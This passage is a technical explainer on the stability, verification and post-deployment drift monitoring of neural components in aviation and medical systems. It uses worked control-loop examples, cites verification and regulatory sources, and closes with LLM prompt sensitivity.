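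Averaging can also weaken perturbations that exploit one network's weights. In a mathematical model of simple networks, D'Amour and colleagues found that a small shift in the inputs, chosen to increase one network's error, roughly tripled that error but hardly affected an equally accurate network with different random weights. Someone who knows all the networks can still choose a perturbation that increases the error of their average.

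The aircraft would have to run all 16 networks on every picture within the time allowed for one answer, and any certificate would have to cover the average of their estimates. In return, disagreement among the networks can serve as a warning in flight. If the 16 estimates for a picture differ by 200 metres, the system can withhold its answer and tell the crew. D'Amour and colleagues note that groups of networks have proved effective at detecting unfamiliar inputs in this way. The warning fails when all the networks have learned the same misleading pattern, as they might if the hangars at every training airport were the same distance from the runway.

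## What happens when the system's output changes its next input?

Engineers can test the runway camera on thousands of stored pictures, but the network's errors don't change those pictures. In flight, each estimate affects where the camera takes its next picture, so a camera that passed every test on stored pictures can still make the aircraft weave. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, observe that a recent definition of stability for AI focuses on changes in the data, while control engineers use the word for systems that move, as in the closed-loop stability of an aircraft and its autopilot.

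### A loop with one number

Suppose a number, the state, measures how far a machine is from where it should be. Without control, the state is multiplied by 1.2 at every step. A controller measures the state and subtracts 0.7 times the measured value, so a state of *x* becomes 1.2*x* − 0.7*x* = 0.5*x*. A deviation of 10 shrinks to 5, then 2.5, then 1.25.

If the correction is always wrong by the same amount *e*, the next state is 0.5*x* + *e*. The state stops changing when *x* = 0.5*x* + *e*, which gives *x* = 2*e*. With a weaker correction of 0.25 times the measured state, the next state is 0.95*x* + *e*, and the machine settles at 20*e*. The same error has ten times the effect in the second loop. Tests of the component alone measure *e* but can't show where the machine will settle.

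Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel. If the error varies independently from step to step with a standard deviation of *e*, the state typically strays by about 1.2*e* with the strong correction and 3.2*e* with the weak one. So a distance estimate that is always 10 metres short may be worse for an autopilot than one that scatters by 10 metres in both directions, even if both have the same typical error on a test set.

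Delay causes a different kind of failure. The table shows the state after a deviation of 10, assuming that the earlier measurements were also 10:

| Correction | Age of measurement | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 5 | Step 8 | Step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | Current | 10 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 0.7 | One step | 10 | 5.0 | −1.0 | −4.7 | −2.6 | 2.4 | −1.0 |
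| 0.7 | Two steps | 10 | 5.0 | −1.0 | −8.2 | −15.3 | 3.7 | 21.5 |
| 0.25 | Two steps | 10 | 9.5 | 8.9 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 4.7 | 3.2 |

When the measurement is one step old, the controller keeps pushing after the state has passed zero, so the state overshoots, but the swings get smaller. When the measurement is two steps old, they grow by about 6% a step. The controller uses the same formula in the first three rows and computes it correctly every time, so no test on separate inputs could distinguish these loops.

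The weaker correction still works with the older measurement, but it lets a constant error grow to 20*e*. Engineers who weaken a controller's correction to protect against delay may therefore make the controller more vulnerable to a constant error.

A loop can also take the system away from the data its developers tested it on. If the camera's distance estimates are too short early in the approach, the aircraft descends below the usual path and photographs the runway from an angle that may be rare in the test set. The network's errors may be larger at that angle, which can take the aircraft farther from the path.

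### A quantity that falls at every step

To prove that a loop settles, engineers look for a Lyapunov function, a quantity that is zero at the intended state, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. It is like the energy of a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl. For the 0.7 controller with a current measurement, the square of the state works, because each step halves the state, which cuts its square to a quarter.

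This fails when the measurement is one step old, since the state sometimes moves away from zero before it returns. The function then has to include the previous state, *y*. One that works is

*V* = *x*² − 1.2*xy* + 0.7*y*².

For the second row of the table, *V* starts at 50 and falls by exactly 30% at every step, to 35, 24.5 and 17.15, even when the state itself is swinging outwards. No Lyapunov function exists for the loop with the two-step-old measurement, because that loop does not settle.

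Real machines can also apply only a limited correction. If the correction can't exceed 7 in either direction, a state of 35 stays at 35, because 1.2 × 35 − 7 = 35, and any larger state grows without end. The loop returns to zero only if it starts between −35 and 35. A stability claim is incomplete unless it includes this set of starting states, which control engineers call the region of attraction.

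Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to check a neural controller with the same verification program that proves stability to input changes. The developers propose a function *V*, which may itself be a neural network, and choose a box of states around the target and a level *ρ*. For every state in the box where *V* is below *ρ*, the program has to prove that

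- *V* falls by at least a stated fraction *κ* in the next step, and
- the next state is still inside the box.

If both hold, every state in the box with *V* below *ρ* belongs to the region of attraction. Without the second condition, *V* could fall while the machine moves out of the box, where the proof does not apply.

The method can also allow for disturbances. If a disturbance adds at most *v* to *V* at each step, and the loop otherwise removes at least a fraction *κ* of *V*, then *V* stays below *ρ* as long as it starts there and *v*/*κ* is no larger than *ρ*. When *V* is the size of the state, *κ* is 0.5 for the strong controller and 0.05 for the weak one, so *v*/*κ* gives the same limits as before, 2*e* and 20*e*.

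Proofs often fail close to the target, where *V* and its decrease are both nearly zero. In the continuous-time version, Li and colleagues leave out a small region around the target and prove that the machine enters it and stays there. That is enough if the region is smaller than the tolerance in the specification.

Developers can also train the controller and *V* together and include the verification program's bounds in the training objective. Li and colleagues report that, for a simulated quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) moving in a vertical plane, this produced a controller that was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples.

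### The network as an uncertain gain

Another approach ignores most of the network's details. Engineers establish only that its output always lies between, say, 0.3 and 1.8 times the measured state, then treat the output as a correction whose multiplier, or gain, is unknown but within that range. In the loop without delay, the next state is then between −0.6 and 0.9 times the present one, so the deviation shrinks by at least 10% at every step for any gain in the range. The same proof covers a retrained network if its gain stays in the range.

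Measurement delay narrows the range of gains for which the loop settles. In the example loop with a constant gain, that range is 0.2 to 2.2 when the measurement is current, 0.2 to 1 when it is one step old, and 0.2 to about 0.57 when it is two steps old.

A network's gain usually changes from state to state, and a loop with delay can be unstable even if it would be stable with any one of those gains held constant. When the measurement is one step old, the state settles under a constant gain of either 0.25 or 0.95. If the controller repeatedly uses 0.25 for one step and 0.95 for the next three, the deviation grows by about 4.5% every four steps. Engineers therefore need one Lyapunov function that decreases for every gain in the range. *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025) describes a related but more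 detailed method, which represents the loop by polynomial equations and inequalities and uses an optimisation program to search for a Lyapunov function. If the description of the network is too loose, the search may find nothing even though the loop is stable.

### Computing every state the loop can enter

Reachability analysis starts with a set of possible states and calculates a set that is certain to contain every state the system could reach one step later, then repeats this for as many steps as needed. The system is safe over that period if none of the sets includes a forbidden state.

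Keeping the sets small is difficult. Suppose the one-number loop starts between 9 and 11, with the 0.7 controller and no delay. The state before correction is between 10.8 and 13.2, and the correction is between 6.3 and 7.7. A program that treats these ranges as independent calculates that the next state is between 3.1 and 6.9, but the true range is 4.5 to 5.5. After ten steps, the calculated range is about 1,200 wide, while the true one is 0.002 wide. To avoid this error, the program has to account for a large state also causing a large correction.

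Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, built a program called CLIPPER that does this by computing bounds for the network and the machine's equations together. It also uses branch and bound, and can split the states halfway through the period as well as those at the start. They compared it with five other programs on twelve tasks from a yearly competition, using a desktop computer with one graphics card. In eight of the tasks the safety requirement appears to hold, and CLIPPER proved it in six. The table shows seven of the eight:

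| Task | State variables | Neurons in hidden layers | Time covered | Fastest proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe gap behind a braking car | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 0.5 s (CLIPPER) |
| Keep a rotating body out of an unsafe position | 6 | 192 | 3 s | 2.4 s (CROWN-Reach) |
| Drive a small vehicle to a target | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 13.3 s (CORA) |
| Steer a robot past an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 265 s (CORA) |
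| The same, trained to resist perturbations | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 7.4 s (CORA) |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below a speed limit | 4 | 512 | 40 s | None |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 192 | 5 s | None |

The controllers are tiny compared with the networks that can be verified outside a loop, which can have millions of weights. One reason is that a proof over 50 steps has to cover 50 copies of the network and of the machine's equations. The size of the starting region probably matters too. The docking task has only four state variables and linear equations, but the spacecraft may start anywhere in a square 36 units wide, while the small vehicle starts in one 0.05 units wide.

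The two robot controllers suggest that input stability can help to prove closed-loop safety. They have the same design and task, but CORA took 36 times as long on the ordinary controller as on the more stable one, and CLIPPER took eight times as long.

Verification has also become much faster. For the small vehicle, an older program called OVERTVerify took four and a half hours to prove what CORA proved in 13 seconds. However, every proof in the table covers only a few simulated seconds, whereas a Lyapunov proof has no such time limit.

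### A camera in a braking loop

The published case closest to the runway camera is an emergency braking system whose network uses an image of a stopped obstacle to set the brakes 20 times a second. Cai, Fan and Bak (2025) divided the possible combinations of distance and speed into 10,000 cells. After 374 hours of computing on graphics processors, there were 3,868 cells for which they could neither prove the system safe nor find a crash.

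Akinwande and colleagues settled another 1,116 cells, which left more than a quarter of the original 10,000 undecided. In their results, a simple argument about stopping distance accounts for 1,105 of the 1,116, because the vehicle slows down enough even if the network applies no braking. Analysing the network contributed very little. Designers may therefore gain more from a system that stays safe when the network is wrong than from a better verification program.

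### Learned controllers and collision avoidance

Developers often train a neural controller to imitate a slower one. The small vehicle's network, for example, learned from a program that plans ahead and recalculates its plan at every step. In reinforcement learning, the controller instead tries out actions, usually in a simulator, and training adjusts its weights to increase a numerical reward. This exposes the controller to the consequences of its own errors, unlike training on separate examples. But a high reward only shows that the loop behaved well in the situations that came up. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) notes that most learned controllers have no formal guarantee of stability.

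Proofs of stability are possible for small systems. In a numerical test, *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) obtained a controller for an iron ball held up by a magnet, a system with three state variables. A general-purpose solver then confirmed the Lyapunov conditions throughout a stated region.

ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision avoidance system, originally stored its advice in lookup tables of more than 2 gigabytes, too large for older aircraft computers. The 45 small neural networks that approximate those tables need about 3 megabytes. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) explains that each piece of advice depends on the previous one as well as on the positions and speeds of the two aircraft. Checking each piece of advice separately therefore doesn't show that the aircraft will miss each other.

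*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) used reachability analysis to prove two simplified systems safe, one for climbing and descending and one for turning. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe the climbing and descending system as it appears in the yearly competition. The system gives one of nine instructions every second, and it fails if the two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other. In the model, the aircraft with the system keeps a constant horizontal speed and the other flies straight and level.

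The result for ACAS Xu itself was less reassuring. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, worked backwards from collisions to find the situations that could lead to them. They found the networks unsafe in an approximation of the loop that rounds the state to a grid, even though they assumed perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows every instruction immediately, and an intruder that only flies straight. The networks imitate an early prototype, so the finding does not show whether the final lookup tables are safe. But it shows why the earlier checks of the separate networks could not replace an analysis of the whole encounter.

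### What the proofs assume about the machine

All these proofs are about equations that model the physical system. In the one-number example, suppose the state actually grows by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.2. The strong controller still works, since 1.3 − 0.7 = 0.6. The weak one fails, since 1.3 − 0.25 = 1.05, even though the proof that it works for a factor of 1.2 is correct.

The equations usually describe continuous motion, and Akinwande and colleagues converted them into steps by assuming that the rate of change stays constant during each step. This can change the behaviour. For example, a weight on a frictionless spring that takes 6.3 seconds per swing should swing by the same amount forever. In the stepwise version, the swing grows by 41% per step with one-second steps and by 0.5% per step with steps of a tenth of a second. One of the eight tasks, which the table omits, is a cart on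 such a spring, and the paper gives its time step as one second. With that step, the cart would leave its permitted range within three steps whatever the controller did, yet the paper reports a proof that it stays inside. The proof presumably used a shorter step.

Timing assumptions can also affect the verdict. Most programs in the 2025 competition modelled the controller as updating its output at fixed intervals and holding it in between. One program, immrax, modelled continuous updates, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues report that this led to different results on two of the twelve tasks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the next round, in which four programs, including immrax, again tackled twelve tasks.

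Sometimes a second neural network models part of the physical system. Ladner and colleagues describe quadrotor stability problems in which a small network approximates the drone's motion, because its simple operations are easier to verify than the original equations. In the braking study, a network generated the pictures from the distance and four small random numbers, so the results cover only generated pictures, not everything a real camera might record. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) lists producing correct and useful simplified environments as an open challenge for verifying reinforcement learning.

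Engineers can keep a proof valid for the real machine by measuring how far the equations differ from it, then allowing for a disturbance at least that large at every step. Few of the competition tasks include such a disturbance. In the table, only the small vehicle task has any disturbance, an error of at most 0.0001 in the vehicle's acceleration.

### Plans that change too much

A planner chooses a sequence of actions, and a scheduler decides when each should happen. Both often search for the best answer under the current data, and a tiny change in the data can make a completely different answer the best one. Suppose a rescue helicopter has to visit three sites. The trip takes 60 minutes in the order north, east, south, and 61 minutes in the reverse order. If a change in the wind adds two minutes to the first route only, the reverse order becomes the best plan. Switching saves one minute,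 but the crews at all three sites have to prepare for a different arrival time.

A helicopter's position in flight is part of the data for its next plan, so a planner that responds to every shift in the wind could send it back and forth between two sites. Engineers can prevent this by having the planner switch to a new plan only if it saves more than, say, five minutes.

*The Metrics Matter!* (2014) defines plan stability by how much a new plan differs from the original. One way to measure the difference is to count the actions that appear in only one of the two plans. If the new plan drops three of the original's ten actions and adds two others, the difference is five. The term comes from a 2006 study by Fox and colleagues and, according to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), is an analogy with control theory. The analogy is loose, because a planner that never changed its plan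 would have perfect plan stability even if a bridge on the route had collapsed.

When events disrupt a plan, the software can replan from scratch or repair the old plan by changing only what no longer works. Fox and colleagues compared the two on standard planning problems, including one about drivers, trucks and deliveries. *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (2026) summarises their results. In the delivery problem, repair changed 8.9% of the actions in the first step of the plan, while replanning changed 66.0%. Those are the actions people are most likely to have begun. Replanning sometimes kept only 15–20% of the original plan, and repair's advantage grew with the size of the problem. Repair was also faster.

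In a newer experiment with travel itineraries by Yuan and colleagues, repair kept 86–92% of the itinerary and replanning kept 57–65%. Repairing the plan level by level succeeded at least as often as replanning in most conditions. But replanning succeeded more often when several disruptions occurred together and the strongest AI model made the new plan, although repair was still six times more stable. The better choice in such cases depends on how much harm the changes would do. An extra change is a nuisance to a tourist, but in an operating theatre it could mean that the wrong equipment is ready.

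### Computing deadlines

The time a controller or planner takes to compute an answer acts as a delay. If the 0.7 controller takes two steps to compute its correction, the loop behaves as it does with a two-step-old measurement, and the swings grow. A slower network with smaller errors can therefore control a machine worse than a faster, less accurate one. Engineers can sometimes compensate by predicting the present state from the old measurement, but the prediction relies on the same equations as the proofs.

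Software may instead discard an answer that misses its deadline. If the machine gets no correction in that step, the state grows by a factor of 1.2, while a step with the 0.7 controller and a current measurement multiplies it by 0.5. The loop settles if the controller misses three deadlines out of four, because 1.2³ × 0.5 = 0.86, but the state grows if it misses four out of five, because 1.2⁴ × 0.5 = 1.04. With the weaker controller, even one miss in four makes the state grow, since 1.2 × 0.95³ = 1.03. A specification therefore has to cover how often the software may be late and what the machine does when that happens.

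Average computing time is a poor guide to whether a planner will meet its deadline, because a search can take far longer for some inputs than for very similar ones. A planner that misses its deadline needs a fallback, such as the old plan, if that is still safe, or a simple manoeuvre that engineers have checked in advance. Some planners find a usable answer quickly and improve it until time runs out. They meet the deadline, but their answer can depend on how busy the computer is, so the same data may lead to different plans. Engineers should test these planners on the computer used in service, with its other programs running.

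## What happens when conditions change after the system has been tested?

The runway camera may pass every test, both on stored pictures and in the loop with the autopilot, but drift can still make those results out of date, even if the network doesn't change.

### Three kinds of drift

Statisticians describe a source of data by the probability *P*(*x*, *y*) of each combination of an input *x* and a right answer *y*. They can split it in two ways:

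*P*(*x*, *y*) = *P*(*x*) × *P*(*y* | *x*) = *P*(*y*) × *P*(*x* | *y*),

where the bar means "given". Each kind of drift changes one of these parts.

| What changes | Usual name | Example for the runway camera |
|---|---|---|
| The inputs, *P*(*x*) | Covariate shift | Snow hides the painted markings |
| How often each outcome occurs, *P*(*y*) | Label shift | Crews start switching the estimator off at 1 kilometre instead of 300 metres |
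| The relation between input and right answer, *P*(*y* \| *x*) | Concept drift | An airport moves the start of its landing surface 200 metres along the tarmac |

The second kind can change the average error even if the network processes every picture as before. Suppose half the test pictures came from within 1 kilometre, with an average error of 5 metres, and half from farther away, with an average error of 25 metres. The overall average is 15 metres. Once crews stop using the estimator within 1 kilometre, the average rises to 25 metres.

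Label shift can also change how likely an alert is to be right. Suppose an alarm detects 80% of patients with an infection and wrongly flags 10% of the others. If 20 patients in 1,000 have the infection, the alarm flags 16 of them and 98 uninfected patients, so 14% of its alerts are right. If 60 have it, the alarm flags 48 of them and 94 uninfected patients, so 34% of its alerts are right. If doctors had learned to ignore most of the alerts, a much larger share of the alerts they ignored would then be real infections.

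### What a monitor can see without the right answers

In service, a monitor always has the system's inputs and outputs, but often not the right answers. It can detect snow, because the pictures look different, and it may also detect label shift. Suppose a classifier sorts pictures of runways into "near" and "far" and is right 90% of the time for each. If a share *q* of the pictures are really far, the classifier will label 0.9*q* + 0.1(1 − *q*) of them "far". If it labels 66% "far", *q* must be 70%. This calculation assumes that near and far runways still look as they did in the tests. If haze has made near runways look far, the estimate of *q* will be wrong.

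If the right answer for a given input changes but the distribution of inputs does not, no monitor can detect the change without some information about the right answers. A frozen network's outputs depend only on its inputs, so their distribution stays the same too. When an airport moves the start of its landing surface, it also repaints the markings, which alters the pictures, but the markings cover so few pixels that a monitor tracking brightness and contrast would probably miss the change.

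A monitor can also raise an alarm about a harmless change, such as a hangar painted a new colour. An alarm about inputs is therefore a reason to check the system's accuracy, but it does not measure how much accuracy the system has lost.

Engineers could check each of the camera system's estimates against satellite positioning after the flight, but they would need to keep the airport coordinates up to date. If the database still contains the old start of the landing surface, a network that uses the hangars to estimate distance will produce estimates that match it, and both will be wrong by 200 metres. In medicine, the patient's outcome may not be known for weeks, and the system may have changed it. If an alert leads to early treatment that prevents serious illness, a correct warning may look like a false alarm.

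### Detecting drift step by step

*Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* (2026), a study of how to assure such systems throughout their life, describes drift monitoring as continuously checking inputs and outputs for departures from a baseline. Test data make a better baseline than training data, because a network usually gives more confident and accurate answers on pictures it has trained on. The baseline should also stay fixed, because a monitor that compares each week only with the week before may miss a gradual change, such as the onset of winter.

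Next, the engineers reduce each picture to a few numbers, such as its brightness, its contrast and the distance estimate, and compare recent values with the baseline. For brightness, they can use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which calculates the share of pictures below each brightness level in both sets and finds the largest gap between the shares. With 5,000 baseline pictures and 500 recent ones, chance alone produces a gap above about 6 percentage points only one time in twenty. With 50,000 recent pictures, that threshold falls to about 2 points, so a large fleet will set off alarms for changes too small to matter. Both thresholds assume that the pictures are independent, but here too, pictures from the same flight are not.

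The more features a monitor checks, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm. If it tests ten independent features every day and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40% a day. Engineers can reduce this to about 5% by lowering the chance for each feature to 0.5%, but the monitor will then take longer to detect a real change.

When the right answers are available, engineers can monitor the error rate directly. Suppose a system normally gets 1% of its decisions wrong, and the rate rises to 3%. In 500 checked decisions, the engineers would normally expect 5 errors, with a standard deviation of √(500 × 0.01 × 0.99), or 2.2. They could set a limit three standard deviations above the average, at 11.7, so that 12 or more errors trigger an alarm. After the rise, they would expect 15 errors and have an 82% chance of seeing at least 12. If they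 check 500 decisions a day, the chance of detecting the rise within two days is 97%.

At 20 checks a day, the same 500 take 25 days to collect. The engineers can use smaller batches, but the normal error rate will then raise more false alarms:

| Checks in a batch, at 20 a day | Errors that raise the alarm | Chance that a batch reveals the rise | Average time to notice it | Average time between false alarms |
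|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 (1 day) | 2 | 12% | 8 days | 2 months |
| 100 (5 days) | 4 | 35% | 2 weeks | 9 months |
| 500 (25 days) | 12 | 82% | 1 month | 13 years |

If the system makes 500 decisions a day and staff can check only 20 of them, a rise in the error rate from 1% to 3% could go undetected for a month. That rise causes about 10 extra errors a day, or about 300 over the month.

Batches also waste information, because each one starts again from zero. A running total called a CUSUM (cumulative sum) avoids this. The monitor adds 1 for every error, subtracts 0.02 for every checked decision, and resets the total to zero if it would go negative. At an error rate of 1%, the total tends to fall by 0.01 per decision and stays near zero. At 3%, it tends to rise by 0.01. If the alarm limit is 5, the monitor takes a little under 500 decisions on average to detect the rise, which is about a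 day at 500 checks a day and about three weeks at 20. The number subtracted has to lie between the normal error rate and the rate engineers want to detect. A rise to only 1.5% could go undetected for a long time, because the total would still tend to fall.

### Monitoring the operational design domain

Drift monitors detect patterns across many cases, so they may react too late for the first aircraft that meets the new conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) therefore needs to be checked on every approach. Some of its limits are easy to check from other instruments and records. The time and place show whether it is day, an airport database shows whether the runway is paved, and a weather report gives the visibility. If any condition is not met, the system withholds its estimate.

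If visibility hovers around the 5-kilometre limit during an approach, a simple check will switch the estimate on and off repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a higher visibility, such as 5.5 kilometres, before switching the estimate back on.

These checks can only enforce the ODD as the developers wrote it, so they would let the camera run on a clear afternoon with snow on the runway. A novelty detector, which compares each picture with the training data, may catch this case, and so may disagreement between several networks. If the snow causes large errors, the quickest remedy is often to exclude snow-covered runways from the ODD until the developers have retrained and retested the network.

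### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

A well-documented case of drift comes from the early months of the COVID-19 pandemic, when many American hospitals were using a commercial model to warn staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the daily number of alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%. The share of patients with an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

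More than one kind of drift probably occurred. Hospitals had postponed planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, which changed the inputs. COVID-19 also causes fever and rapid breathing, so the same measurements may no longer have implied the same chance of bacterial sepsis. The study counted alerts but not how many were false, so it can't separate these explanations. However, counting alerts doesn't require knowing which patients had sepsis, and anyone who plotted the count would have noticed a change this large within days.

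Smaller changes are harder to judge. Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, tested three detection methods on chest X-rays from before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. The X-rays changed detectably when COVID-19 arrived, but the model's measured performance stayed about the same. They concluded that tracking a model's performance is a poor way to detect changes in its inputs, and that detection depends heavily on the number of images. An input monitor in that hospital would have correctly detected the change, but retraining might not have been worthwhile.

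In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment of Clinical AI Models*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) went on to test whether acting on such alarms helps. They used past records from seven Toronto hospitals and a model that predicted patient deaths. Updating the model when a monitor detected drift improved its predictions during the pandemic. Because the experiment replayed old data, it didn't test whether busy staff would investigate the alarms or how many false ones they would tolerate. For aviation, *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems* finds that practical guidance for the period after deployment is still vague, or leaves the methods to developers and operators.

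### Freeze, retrain or keep learning?

Once drift appears, developers can leave the network as it is and restrict its use. They can also retrain it, on a schedule or after an alarm, and release a new frozen version, or let it keep learning in service, which engineers call online learning. According to *Certification of AI-Based Aviation Systems*, the US Federal Aviation Administration calls a system that finished training before deployment "learned AI" and one that adapts during operation "learning AI", and its roadmap assigns additional oversight to learning AI.

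The argument for adaptation is that a frozen model gets worse as conditions move away from those in its training data. Suppose its error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.2 percentage points a month, and every update brings it back to 1%. The average error rate is 2.2% with yearly updates and 1.3% with quarterly updates. A system that learned every day could stay close to 1%.

But each update can introduce a fault. If 5% of updates have a serious fault that the tests miss, updating yearly gives a 5% chance of releasing one in any year, and updating quarterly gives a 19% chance. How often to update therefore depends on how reliable the tests are and how fast the model decays, which has to be measured. A model of a process that hardly changes, such as the way a metal part bends under a load, may need no updates for years, and updating it would add risk for no benefit.

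Online learning makes testing much harder. A network trained on pictures from a snowy January may lose some of its accuracy on summer pictures, a failure that researchers call catastrophic forgetting. If each of 100 aircraft learns from its own flights, the fleet soon has 100 different networks, none of which is the one the developers tested. After an accident, investigators would need the network's exact weights from that moment to reproduce its answer. The network may also reinforce its own errors if it treats the flight paths that its estimates produced as examples of good approaches.

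Designers can sometimes get part of the benefit by limiting what the system may learn. The camera could keep its weights fixed and learn only a constant correction of up to 20 metres, for example to compensate for a slightly tilted mounting. A proof that small changes to a picture move the estimate by at most 20 metres would remain valid, because adding the same constant to both estimates doesn't change the difference between them. The correction could add at most 20 metres to any error, and the developers could test the loop at both extremes before release. A constant correction wouldn't help with snow, which affects some pictures much more than others.

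### What regulators allow

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) said in its 2024 guidance that it would not accept online learning at that stage, and the rules it proposed in November 2025 kept that position. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article on the proposal, EASA says that "continuous or online learning during operations is not permitted in certified environments" for now. Developers may retrain a system offline and introduce the new version through a controlled, documented process, and the system is monitored in service for loss of performance. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, a summary by the drone publisher 120mAGL, says the proposed specifications do not cover online learning.

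EASA published a new draft of its guidance in June 2026. The announcement (EASA, 2026) lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation as additions but does not mention online learning, so it contains no sign that EASA's position on online learning has changed. The addition of reinforcement learning does not necessarily mean that it has, because a controller can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then enter service with frozen weights.

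The proposed rules are not final. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that EASA had yet to respond to public comments on them, and that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation. In a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) suggested asking developers how they would detect and manage data drift and declining performance after deployment.

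The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device makers agree on updates in advance through a predetermined change control plan. A manufacturer with such a plan does not have to submit a new marketing application for each change the plan covers (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), describes which modifications still require a new application.

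The plan has three parts, which Vecchione listed in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan* when an earlier version of the guidance appeared in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the intended modifications, explains how it will develop, validate and implement them, and assesses their impact. A hypothetical plan for a sepsis model might allow retraining twice a year on new records with the same inputs. It might require the new version to detect at least 80% of cases in a fixed test set, with the detection rate falling by no more than 2 percentage points in any age group. If the new version missed either target, the old one would stay in use. Extending the model from adults to children would fall outside this plan.

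The FDA's guidance covers updates that software makes automatically as well as those that people make, so in principle it allows a system that learns while in use. The manufacturer would still have to specify in advance what the system may change and how to check the result. The two regulators differ less on ordinary retraining, since both allow it with documented controls. The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the FDA's guidance documents describe the agency's current thinking and do not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

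### What to retest after an update

A retrained network is a new network, even if its design is the same. Some of the old evidence can still apply, depending on how the developers obtained it:

| Earlier evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on stored pictures | Repeat on the old test set and on pictures from the new conditions |
| Searches and certificates for input stability | Repeat, because they apply to the old weights |
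| Comparison of networks from different seeds | Repeat if the data or the training procedure has changed |
| Proof of closed-loop stability | Keep it if it covers a range of gains and the new network stays within that range, otherwise repeat |
| Computing time | Repeat if the network's size or the computer has changed |
| Baseline and limits of the drift monitor | Recalculate, because the same pictures now produce different outputs |

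An updated system can be more accurate on average and still make new mistakes. Suppose the old version gets 30 of 1,000 test cases wrong and the new one gets 20 wrong. The new version may have corrected 25 of the old errors and made 15 new ones. The developers need to examine those 15, especially if they all come from one airport or if crews have learned to rely on the system in the conditions where the errors occur.

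Developers should also compare each version with the original, not only with its predecessor. If the rule allows accuracy to fall by 0.1 percentage points per update, 20 updates can each pass and together lower accuracy by 2 points. If developers also reuse one test set for every update, they gradually select versions that happen to do well on it. Keeping the old set for comparison and adding new cases each time addresses both problems.

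Changes elsewhere in the product can require the same tests even if the network's weights stay fixed. A new lens, a different image-compression program or a camera mounted a few centimetres lower will alter every picture the network receives.

Before a new version replaces the old one, developers can run both side by side and record the new version's answers without acting on them. mefby's *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on EASA's latest draft, reports that the draft allows for such "shadow operations" to collect real-world data. Running the new camera network this way exposes it to real weather and sensor noise at little risk. However, the old version is still steering the aircraft, so developers also have to test the new one in a closed loop, first in a simulator and then on supervised flights.

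## How stable are large language models as components?

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Because it can read ordinary language and operate other software, developers are trying it in work such as medical triage and cockpit procedures. Suppose an airline uses one to sort pilots' reports about the runway camera. Each prompt contains fixed instructions followed by a report, and the model must answer "ground the aircraft", "inspect before the next flight" or "no action". The airline needs the decision to depend on the fault, not on how the pilot described it or how busy the computer was.

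### Why the usual measures fit text badly

A stability claim about the camera applies to picture changes up to a set limit, say two brightness levels per pixel. Text has no similar measure of how small a change is. "The estimate jumped before landing" and "The estimate never jumped before landing" differ by one word but need different decisions. "Distance reading leapt about on short final" shares no words with the first sentence but should lead to the same decision.

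Testers can use a program to score how similar two texts are in meaning, but the score may not predict whether a model will treat them alike. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested reworded instructions for models that grade other models' answers. The similarity between two instructions had a correlation of −0.11 with the agreement between the resulting grades, which is indistinguishable from zero. All the instructions were rewordings of the same request, so their similarity probably varied little, which tends to weaken a correlation.

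Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, adapted the slope-based analysis used for pictures to language models. They derived an approximate limit on how far a rewording can move the probability of the model's next word, and this limit correlated strongly with an existing measure of prompt sensitivity. However, slopes describe small, smooth changes, and replacing a word is an abrupt change. Liu and Chu also found that the fixed text around a question usually affected the model's scores more than the question did.

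No formula describes every text with a given meaning, so it isn't clear which inputs a robustness certificate should cover. Testers instead write lists of variants and check that each one keeps the original meaning.

| What testers vary | Example for the pilots' reports |
|---|---|
| Wording | "The estimate jumped" becomes "The reading leapt" |
| Formatting | The report arrives as a list instead of a paragraph |
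| Order of options | "No action" comes first instead of last |
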